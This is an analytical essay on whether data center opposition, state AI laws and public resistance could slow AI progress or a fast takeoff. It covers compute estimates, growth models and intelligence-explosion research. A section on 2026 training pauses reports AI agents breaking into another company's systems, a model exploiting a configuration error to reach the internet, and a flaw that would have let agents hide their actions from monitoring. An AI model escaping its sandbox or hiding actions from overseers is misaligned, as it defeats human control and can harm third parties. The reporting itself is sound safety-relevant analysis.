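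The Illinois and California laws would lose their force if Congress took away states' power to regulate AI, which it had not done by the end of November 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year halt on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

The Trump administration then tried to discourage state AI laws without new federal legislation. Its December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the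 Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes the commission's authority to do this.

Legal pressure can change a law before a court rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. The new version relies mainly on notifying the people affected, and a privacy group says it drops important safety and testing requirements.

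The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the administration's approach. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. It covers developers that train very large models, and would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. But it would preserve state rules for companies and people who use AI, so the limits on AI therapy and on firing decisions made only by AI would probably survive.

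After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association also asked Congress to let states govern how people use AI in areas that states already oversee.

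Technology companies still want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads an industry group, argues that different state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects even to a temporary override of state laws, saying of a proposed three-year limit on state action that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

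## How much blocked construction slows AI

Delaying data centers gives opponents leverage over AI companies only if it deprives those companies of computing capacity. One estimate suggests the loss is already large. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* cites a calculation by the research firm Bernstein that opposition had "stranded" 38 gigawatts of planned data centers by June 2026. Developers measure a data center's size by the power it can draw, and one gigawatt could supply about a million American homes. According to the same article, all the data centers now operating in the United States draw about 15 gigawatts.

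Analysts who counted only the projects that would open late found far fewer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts to investors, found about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with local restrictions but expected only 1.5 gigawatts to be delayed. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most of the other projects already had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected approval until after the pause ended. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a similar total of 2.3 gigawatts.

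The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. A blocked gigawatt is lost compute only if the developer would otherwise have built it, can't build it later or elsewhere, and can't get the same computing from its existing sites.

### Where the 38 gigawatts come from

Bernstein began publishing a monthly count with its April 2026 figures. The first edition, *US Industrials & Tech* (Dillard, Leslie and colleagues, 2026), put stranded capacity at 32 gigawatts, or 11% of a 295-gigawatt North American pipeline. The share was also 11% in June, when the pipeline was larger. *数据中心项目管道* (Dillard, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the April edition, also gives figures for earlier months.

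| Month | Pipeline (GW) | Under construction (GW) | Stranded (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 94 | 21 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 226 | 42 | 21 |
| April 2026 | 295 | 59 | 32 |

Stranded capacity grew by more than 31 gigawatts in a year, and capacity under construction grew by 37 gigawatts. Opponents were therefore blocking many more proposals while construction nearly tripled.

Many of the stranded projects would not have opened soon anyway. At the recent pace of construction, the industry would need about ten years to build everything in Bernstein's pipeline. Rystad Energy expects developers to finish only 121 of the 300 gigawatts they have announced for 2027 to 2030. If the stranded projects had the same chance of being finished as the rest, about 15 of their 38 gigawatts would have opened by 2030.

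Even 15 gigawatts is probably too high, because opponents tend to stop weaker projects. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, write that opponents often kill speculative rezonings but rarely slow a financed project already underway. They describe Data City, a five-gigawatt campus due to open its first 300 megawatts in 2026. Satellite images show no work at the site, and the developer's website has little besides a contact button. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large users, mostly data centers, although the state's demand has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts.

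Bernstein's total also does not separate projects that a town has stopped for good from those the developer moves elsewhere, as Live in the Future acknowledges.

### Late projects and record construction

The best-known evidence of a slowdown comes from Sightline Climate, a data firm. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline warned that up to half of the data center projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. About five gigawatts were under construction, and up to 11 more showed no sign of construction. A data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so those projects would have to be built quickly to open on time. But Sightline knew of only nine cancellations, and it expected more capacity to open in 2026 than in 2025, when a record of nearly six gigawatts opened even though more than a quarter of planned projects ran late.

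Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute Sightline's figures. By their count from satellite images, two large technology companies alone had more than five gigawatts under construction. SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 over the previous six months by only about 1% for sites that the largest technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for space that other companies build to rent out. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, so it has a commercial reason to criticize Sightline's. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as late. Sightline compares projects with the dates their developers announced, while SemiAnalysis compares them with its own forecast, which had already discounted the least realistic announcements, so a project can open a year later than announced and still match SemiAnalysis's forecast.

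Construction has continued to grow in 2026. The real estate firm CBRE found a record 7.5 gigawatts under construction in North America's eight main markets in the first half of the year, up 25% from a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. The National reports that Cushman & Wakefield, another real estate firm, found a 48% rise in US capacity under construction between December and June. After first-quarter earnings, the Financial Times put the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than the year before.

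These totals can't show that opposition had no effect, because construction might have grown faster without it. The spending figure is a particularly poor measure of capacity because it includes chips and other equipment as well as buildings, and because building costs per megawatt have risen 20% to 25% since 2023.

CBRE also found that only 1.4% of data center space in the main markets was vacant, and that customers had already leased 80% of what was under construction. Rents rose for users of every size. Data center developers can't build fast enough to meet demand, so a lost project probably leaves someone with less compute than they wanted. Large AI developers can usually outbid others for scarce space, and smaller firms may go without.

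### Opposition compared with other shortages

Developers also lack power, equipment and skilled workers. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* names electricity as the biggest obstacle. Proposed projects totaling about 600 gigawatts still need a power supply, and some of the transformers they need take more than three years to arrive. The article cites IIR Energy's forecast that about 37 gigawatts will open in 2027, although more than half of that had not reached land clearing by early August. It also cites SynMax, which allows 18 months from land clearing to completion and expects a little over 20 gigawatts to open that year.

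Rystad Energy finds that slow construction will push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. Political pauses delay far less, because only 16% of the capacity Rystad expects still needs an approval that a new governor or council could withhold.

CBRE gives opposition more weight, describing community engagement as a constraint "on par with power procurement". The two assessments are compatible, because CBRE is describing the choice of new sites, where a hostile council can rule out land with a good power supply. Much of Rystad's near-term capacity is already past site selection. Opposition in 2026 may therefore have its largest effect on data centers due in 2028 or later.

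The causes are hard to separate in a single project. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are building a campus called Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico for OpenAI. They planned to power it with two gas-fired plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source of pollution. State regulators doubted that the plants could stay under that threshold. In March 2026 they postponed their decision and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plans to change its application.

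Oracle then withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. The pipeline company also missed a deadline for clearance from the state's historic preservation office, so the federal energy regulator began a full review. The campus was supposed to start operating in late 2026, but SemiAnalysis now does not expect it to have power until 2029.

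Knuhtsen and colleagues say that organized opposition slowed every step. The size of the delay it caused is hard to estimate because the developers also designed the plants too close to a legal limit, didn't know which turbines they could buy, and depended on a single pipeline that didn't exist. Even if the neighbors had welcomed the project, it would probably have opened late, though perhaps not by more than two years.

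### How lost capacity affects growth

Suppose, as a simplification, that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, so each year's additions equal the existing capacity. If opposition permanently removes 30% of each year's additions, capacity grows by a factor of 1.7 each year instead of 2. A tenfold increase then takes 4.3 years instead of 3.3.

Developers also find better algorithms, which let them do more with the same chips. "Effective compute" is computing capacity multiplied by these efficiency gains. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Effective compute would then grow sixfold a year without opposition (2 × 3) and 5.1-fold with it (1.7 × 3). A hundredfold increase would take about 2.8 years instead of 2.6, a delay of only about three months.

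The table applies the same assumptions to other losses. The percentages are illustrative and don't come from any forecast.

| Share of additions lost each year | Yearly growth in capacity | Years to 10 times the capacity | Years to 100 times the effective compute | Delay in reaching 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0x | 3.3 | 2.6 | None |
| 5% | 1.95x | 3.4 | 2.6 | About two weeks |
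| 10% | 1.9x | 3.6 | 2.6 | About a month |
| 30% | 1.7x | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3 months |
| 50% | 1.5x | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6 months |
| 100% | No growth | Never | 4.2 | 19 months |

The loss of physical capacity looks much more serious than the loss of effective compute because, in this example, most of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms. Even if construction stopped completely, effective compute would still triple every year.

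The example probably understates how much algorithmic progress depends on construction. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a chip shortage could slow algorithmic progress too. If the 30% loss also reduced algorithmic progress from 3x to 2.5x a year, the hundredfold increase would come about seven months late instead of three. How much algorithmic progress depends on compute is disputed, and the answer matters most in a fast takeoff.

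Delays also set capacity back much less than cancellations do. Suppose the same 30% of additions opens one year late instead of never. Capacity still doubles every year but stays 15% below its original path, so it reaches any given level just under three months late. That lag stays constant, while the effect of canceled projects grows each year.

A 30% loss is also far above current estimates. Tom's Hardware reports that 2.3 gigawatts are held up, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027 (a figure unrelated to Bernstein's 38). Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to provide close to 30% of new US capacity in 2028, so a national loss of 30% would be roughly equivalent to nearly every Texas project due that year being delayed past it.

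Texas is still where delays could add up fastest. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that Governor Abbott's August pause on new grid approvals put 20% of the US data center pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Much less capacity is likely to open late. Rystad Energy estimates that about three gigawatts would be late if Governor-elect Hinojosa imposed a new pause in January and kept it until new rules took effect in September 2027. That would rise to seven gigawatts if agencies then took six to eight months to issue approvals.

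If the pauses lasted another year, more than ten gigawatts would open late. The country would have about 170 gigawatts installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a difference of three or four months' growth at the pace Rystad expects by then. But Rystad assumes that developers eventually build every delayed project, so its model doesn't cover the possibility that a long pause causes investors or customers to give up.

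### What existing sites can absorb

A company that can't open a new data center can try to get more from its old ones. New chips usually do more computing for the same electricity, so replacing old servers adds capacity without a rezoning. But the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, and many older buildings cool their servers with air. CBRE finds that converting the cooling can add more than six months to the upgrade.

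Companies can also expand campuses that already have land, power and a working relationship with the town. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, expects this to be much easier than starting new projects, according to TecnoAndroid's *Data center USA, moratorie meno temute*. But some local restrictions cover existing sites too. Hillsboro, Oregon, where the vacancy rate is 0.21%, has a moratorium on both new and expanded data centers.

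On-site power lets developers avoid some of the grid's limits. SemiAnalysis expects it to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028 and forecasts that yearly additions will rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 by 2030. Developers who generate power on site rely less on a utility but more on air permits, which opponents can contest. Cleanview finds that projects with on-site gas account for 56 gigawatts of the planned capacity in states facing a pause, mostly in Texas.

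### "Built somewhere else"

Many in the industry argue that local refusals only change where a data center is built. In *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, Iceotope, which makes server cooling equipment, says the money behind these projects "doesn't disappear, it relocates". The company profits when developers keep building, but much of the evidence supports its claim. CBRE reports that large campuses are spreading to rural Georgia, where developers expect an easier approval process, and to West Texas and Indiana. When Vantage gave up its site in Aurora, Colorado, it was already looking at others.

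Developers also prepare for refusals. Ian Nieboer, an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, explains in Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) that a company needing five sites will look for more if it expects some to fail. The extra sites cost far less than a later delay. Enverus estimates that a developer spends less than $1 million per megawatt before construction, but that a year with the chips delivered and no power to run them costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt.

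Applying in several towns for a single data center distorts counts of blocked projects. Suppose a company needs one data center and applies in three towns. If two refuse and the third agrees, a tracker may record two blocked data centers, even though the company builds the one it needed. Nieboer expects the list of proposed projects to grow because each one has become harder to build.

Relocation still delays a project. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. A developer with a second site ready may lose a few months, but one that has to start again could lose years. A refusal also does more harm late in a project, after the developer has paid for engineering and promised a customer an opening date. Project Jupiter's owners had already built too much to relocate easily, so they kept the site and waited for power.

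### When many states act together

Fortune (2026) argues that many local objections, each reasonable on its own, can add up to a national limit on construction. This becomes more likely as restrictions move from towns to states. A company blocked by one town can usually find another in the same state and on the same grid. If the state stops issuing permits, the company also needs a different power supply, often in a region where it has no agreement with a utility.

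Governors in nine states have promised or imposed a pause. If all nine states enforced one, Cleanview suggests developers could turn to Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, where candidates who supported a moratorium lost, or to Utah and West Virginia. The other 41 states have about 228 gigawatts of planned capacity, nearly twice what Rystad expects the whole country to add from 2027 to 2030. But few of those proposals have secured power, and developers can't transfer five years of transmission planning from Texas to Alabama. More applications would also mean more hearings in towns that haven't yet had to decide.

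A pause would affect some companies much more than others. All of OpenAI's planned construction is in states whose new governors backed a pause during the campaign. TecnoAndroid reports that the company is considering slowing its expansion. If it does, a competitor with more sites in Virginia or Indiana could gain customers, so the total supply of AI might fall by less than OpenAI's supply.

States also have reasons to compete. Powell McCormick said that a newly elected Democratic governor who had campaigned on data centers asked Meta for a meeting because the governor didn't want the jobs to go elsewhere. She didn't name the governor, and Meta benefits if others believe that opposition is softening. Still, a state that pauses construction loses tax revenue and building work to neighbors that haven't paused, which gives its governor a reason to end the pause early.

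New conditions on grid connections could have a more lasting effect. From January 2027, data center companies that sign new power contracts in Virginia will have to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt. Rystad finds that such rules already cover states with more than half of planned capacity, so companies can't easily avoid them by moving to another state. But the rules mainly discourage speculative projects, and a company that is sure it needs the capacity can pay.

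### Moving abroad

Some companies are already building outside the United States. CBRE mentions a $13 billion Meta project near Edmonton, Canada, and a $4.3 billion Amazon campus near Calgary. Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia the day after the November elections, but it must have planned the investment long before then. Elon Musk responded to the elections by promoting data centers in space, which would avoid zoning boards, but no one has yet shown that they can compete on cost.

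Other countries are not always more welcoming to data centers. Korolov (2026) notes in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that many jurisdictions around the world already have moratoriums.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has suggested that chips could move to the Gulf states. Those countries have money and energy, and their governments can approve a site without a contested local vote. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If chips are the scarcest input, any chip installed there would otherwise have gone to an American data center, so the world's total doesn't change. If buildings and power are scarcer, the Gulf could use chips that would have sat idle in the United States. In both cases, blocking a data center in the United States has little effect on global compute,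 although it changes which government has power over the machines.

Some people want to slow AI because they consider it dangerous, and contributors to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk, have debated whether to support land-use opposition for that purpose. In the growth example, losing 30% of additions every year delays a hundredfold increase in effective compute by only about three months, which is some reason to doubt the strategy. If most of the blocked capacity is built in another state or country instead, the delay is even shorter, and some of the compute may end up under weaker oversight.

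A few months of delay could still be valuable to someone who expects dangerous AI soon and believes that researchers or governments would use the time well. A national halt would help them more than separate local fights, because developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. But without an export ban like the one in Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill, it would give companies a strong reason to send their chips to the Gulf.

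## What popular resistance could do in a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff could be over within months, so an ordinary six-month moratorium could outlast much of it. The moratorium's effect would depend on where progress was happening. Progress would probably start inside AI companies, with AI systems doing research on better AI systems. Those systems would then spread through the economy as software and eventually direct the building of robots, factories and power plants. These laboratory, software and industrial stages could overlap, but the public could see and block very different things in each.

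### AI research inside the laboratories

A developer needs no local permit for internal deployment, which is the use of its own AI systems inside the company, including for AI research. If it moves existing chips from serving customers to running research agents, the data center makes the same noise and draws roughly the same power, so a zoning board has nothing new to approve.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that companies would use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else could, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. Some governance now exists. A California law signed later in 2025 requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But neither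 arrangement lets the public vote on how a company uses its own systems.

The clearest public measure of how much AI research is now done by AI comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured, but about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

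The 26% figure describes a share of the work, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Outsiders can't check the figure. Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. It published only the totals, as Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

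METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since tried to measure the speed of research directly. Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview staff. On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. It also found that growth in compute didn't explain the change.

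This is better evidence than the 26%, because outsiders produced it and it concerns speed. It still requires a lot of trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. The index METR used also measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

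Staff estimates are much higher but much less reliable. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticized the company's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Faster work by individuals also doesn't speed up overall progress by the same amount. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts Anthropic's threshold at about 40 times normal working speed, but its own guess is that five times would be enough. The two figures differ so widely partly because researchers spend time waiting for experiments to run, and nobody outside the laboratories knows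 how much a shortage of chips lengthens the wait.

### Can research speed up without more chips?

A software intelligence explosion is self-reinforcing AI progress driven by better algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. If one is possible, a laboratory could go through most of a takeoff without opening another data center.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden analyzed the idea in 2025 for Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assumed AI could do all the work of human AI researchers. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more of these AI systems, which would find still better algorithms. The process would speed up or slow down depending on how quickly good ideas became harder to find.

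Davidson and Houlden express this as a ratio, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 11% less time. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 2.4 times as much research and 19% more time.

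A small difference in *r* can therefore separate a fast takeoff from a slow one. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take about 19 months if *r* is 1.2 and just over six years if it is 0.8. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, but their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit ten years of progress into that time.

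Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, objects that this kind of model assumes enough mediocre researchers can match a brilliant one. His own model separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers must cover more tasks.

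Tadepalli's estimates suggest that capability is improving fast enough, but that efficiency is close to the threshold, at 1.07 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He warns that this isn't a 49% probability, since the inputs are noisy and come from periods when people did most of the research. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage would prevent a takeoff.

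Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer that question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the laboratories responded by using far more compute per researcher, that would suggest compute and labor can replace each other. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

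Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on what they counted as an input. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so extra AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. But experiments on models near the largest size need more compute as those models grow. When they instead counted the number of such experiments a laboratory could run, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that more researchers are useless without more experiments.

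Neither result is firm. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate.

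An elasticity below 1 wouldn't necessarily rule out a dramatic acceleration. Suppose compute and labor start out equally important and the number of chips is fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI researchers could only double the pace of research. With 0.8, they could make it 16 times as fast before the shortage of chips stopped further gains. That acceleration might be enough for a fast takeoff, even if it were temporary.

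Davidson argued in a separate 2025 essay that AI researchers could respond to the chip shortage by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully and by testing many ideas on small models. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second model excludes this benefit. If a laboratory uses better algorithms to make its best model more powerful instead of cheaper, a full-size experiment still takes as many chips as before.

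Small experiments may also miss improvements that help mainly in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli cites, tested older designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at every size contributed the remaining factor of 2.6. A laboratory confined to its existing chips might therefore find fewer improvements than the history of AI suggests.

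Supporters of data center bans also cite a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They say that in the model, a well-timed halt in compute growth slows AI progress about fourfold, and a later halt still slows the takeoff. This effect is much larger than in the earlier growth example, which assumed that algorithms would improve at the same rate without new chips. But a halt in compute growth requires that nobody add capacity anywhere, whereas the local refusals of 2026 have coincided with record construction. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall caused by energy or chips unlikely because it has seen no sign of one so far.

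Opponents of data centers would have the most influence over a takeoff if research needs a growing supply of chips, but that is also when AI is least likely to improve explosively. If AI researchers can make up for missing chips, a takeoff could be very fast, and local refusals to allow data centers would barely affect it.

### When construction still matters

Opposition could still affect a takeoff by reducing the number of chips a laboratory has when the takeoff begins. In both Whitfill and Wu's model and Tadepalli's, the amount of compute affects the speed of research but isn't part of the condition for an explosion, so a smaller stock of chips would slow a takeoff without preventing it.

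If years of opposition left every laboratory with 10% fewer chips than it would have had, research in these models would go at most 10% slower, so each step would take up to 11% longer. At most, a three-month takeoff would last about ten days longer, a one-year takeoff about six weeks longer, and a five-year takeoff almost seven months longer. Rystad Energy's forecast for a long series of state pauses implies a smaller loss, about 4% of US capacity at the end of 2029.

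Opposition could also delay the start of a takeoff. A laboratory may need a larger training run to produce the first AI system that can do most of its research, and that run may need a site that doesn't exist yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes industry leaders' fear that voters will revolt, politicians will block projects and AI companies will run short of the computing power they need to improve their models. This is plausible over several years, since approvals refused in 2026 mostly affect sites due in 2028 or later.

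Towns that rejected new projects after a short takeoff had started would be too late to affect it. Construction usually takes more than a year, so a project rejected on the first day of a one-year takeoff wouldn't have opened before the end anyway. The sites that could open in time would already be under construction, and moratoria rarely stop those.

Laboratories could also take chips from other uses. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted that the leading laboratories didn't yet use most of the world's AI compute, so a laboratory with enough money could try to rent more of it. It could also move chips from its customers to its researchers. But customers pay for many of the chips, and Epoch AI found that their demand was growing much faster than supply. A laboratory couldn't neglect them for long unless its investors were willing to cover the loss. Investors might be willing in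 a short takeoff, and a shortage caused by local opposition would then affect ordinary users of AI before it affected the research that opponents can't see.

### The training pauses of 2026

Some leading AI research stopped in 2026, but not because of pressure from towns or voters. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls.

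In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI started that run on August 28.

Another pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then, the company had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access.

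These pauses disrupted OpenAI's work. The company says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", although it also says the August pause didn't halt all research. The September pause lasted eleven days, which is short compared with a year-long moratorium, but it immediately affected the company's most capable systems, which refusing a building permit couldn't have done.

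OpenAI decided for itself when to stop training and when to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in the company's internal systems in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes.

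Public concern may have made the company more cautious, but the company cited the incidents in its own explanation. Competition also limits how long one company will wait. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic argues that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads. It wants a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and check that the others had done so.

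Employees are best placed to resist during the laboratory stage, because they can see the research and still do much of it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Coxon's departure added to public anxiety shortly before several company leaders called for a slower pace. A mass walkout would disrupt a laboratory much more than one resignation, but the threat would weaken as AI took over more of the research, just as a customer service strike loses force once an AI agent can answer the calls.

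### When the software spreads

The public would notice a takeoff mainly when employers started using the results. Companies have been slow to change how they work, partly because AI agents still need people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that even at Anthropic, which has good reason to use agents well, they spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input. More capable agents would need fewer instructions and approvals, so adoption during a takeoff could be much faster than the 2026 figures suggest.

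It could still be hard to see. Business Today also reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%, a change that outside applicants might never notice.

The possibility of a sudden wave of layoffs is the best reason to doubt that software will keep avoiding a backlash. If thousands of employers dismissed people within a few months and named AI as the reason, workers could connect their job losses to the technology without a researcher's help. They would also have neighbors and relatives in the same position, which would make it easier to organize. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Axios, 55% of adults under 30 were already more concerned than excited about AI, mainly because they feared it would take jobs.

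Experiments have found that warning people about future job losses does little to change their support for limits on automation. This is weak evidence about how people would react to the losses themselves, because someone unmoved by a forecast may respond quite differently to being laid off.

Congress can also act quickly, without waiting for an election, when job losses are sudden and widespread. In March and April 2020, the United States lost about 22 million jobs because of the Covid-19 pandemic. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13 and signed a $2.2 trillion relief law two weeks later.

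The relief law mostly gave people and businesses money, which both parties could support. A law restricting AI would face determined opponents, including companies that had come to depend on AI. Congress might well choose payments again and leave the software in place. Payments would help the people who lost their jobs, but they wouldn't slow the takeoff and might reduce the pressure to slow it.

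Angry workers, even in large numbers, would also have limited ways to stop the software. A strike has little effect if AI can do the strikers' work, though nurses, electricians and dockworkers could still shut down operations that AI can't run. State legislatures could extend licensing rules to other occupations, as Illinois did for therapy. People might also oppose data centers again, but zoning changes generally don't apply to buildings already in lawful use, so a council couldn't easily close a data center that was already running the software.

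Timing is a larger problem for opponents. Employers can't replace workers with an AI system they don't have yet, so most job losses would come after the research that caused them. If the laboratory stage took three months, developers might already have far more powerful systems by the time the first large layoffs made the news. Resistance could then limit how employers used those systems, but it couldn't undo the research.

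### Robots, factories and power plants

An AI system that can design a better robot still needs a factory to build it, and the factory needs land, power and materials. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, describes how very capable AI might transform physical production. At first, AI would tell human workers what to build and how. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Later, robots would replace the workers and build more robots and factories. They estimate that such an economy could double its robots about once a year with existing physical technology, and much faster if it eventually developed advanced nanotechnology.

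These are estimates of what might be technically possible, and no factory yet comes close to reproducing itself. But if Davidson and Hadshar are right about the yearly doubling, permits would matter a great deal, because each new generation of factories would need sites.

If the stock of robots and factories doubled every 12 months, it would be 32 times as large after five years. If each generation had to wait nine months for local approval, about as long as Project Sail in Georgia has been in doubt, each doubling would take 21 months and the stock would be only about seven times as large. A single nine-month delay at the beginning would still leave it about 19 times as large. Repeated local decisions could therefore slow an industrial expansion far more than they could slow AI research on existing chips.

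The industrial stage would also be hard to hide, because residents would see the factories, mines, power lines and trucks. Many would have practical reasons to object that had nothing to do with AI, as the Minnesota farmers did when they fought a power line. Human workers would also have bargaining power while AI still depended on their physical labor. They could refuse to build the machines meant to replace them, but each would give up a wage that might be unusually high during a building boom.

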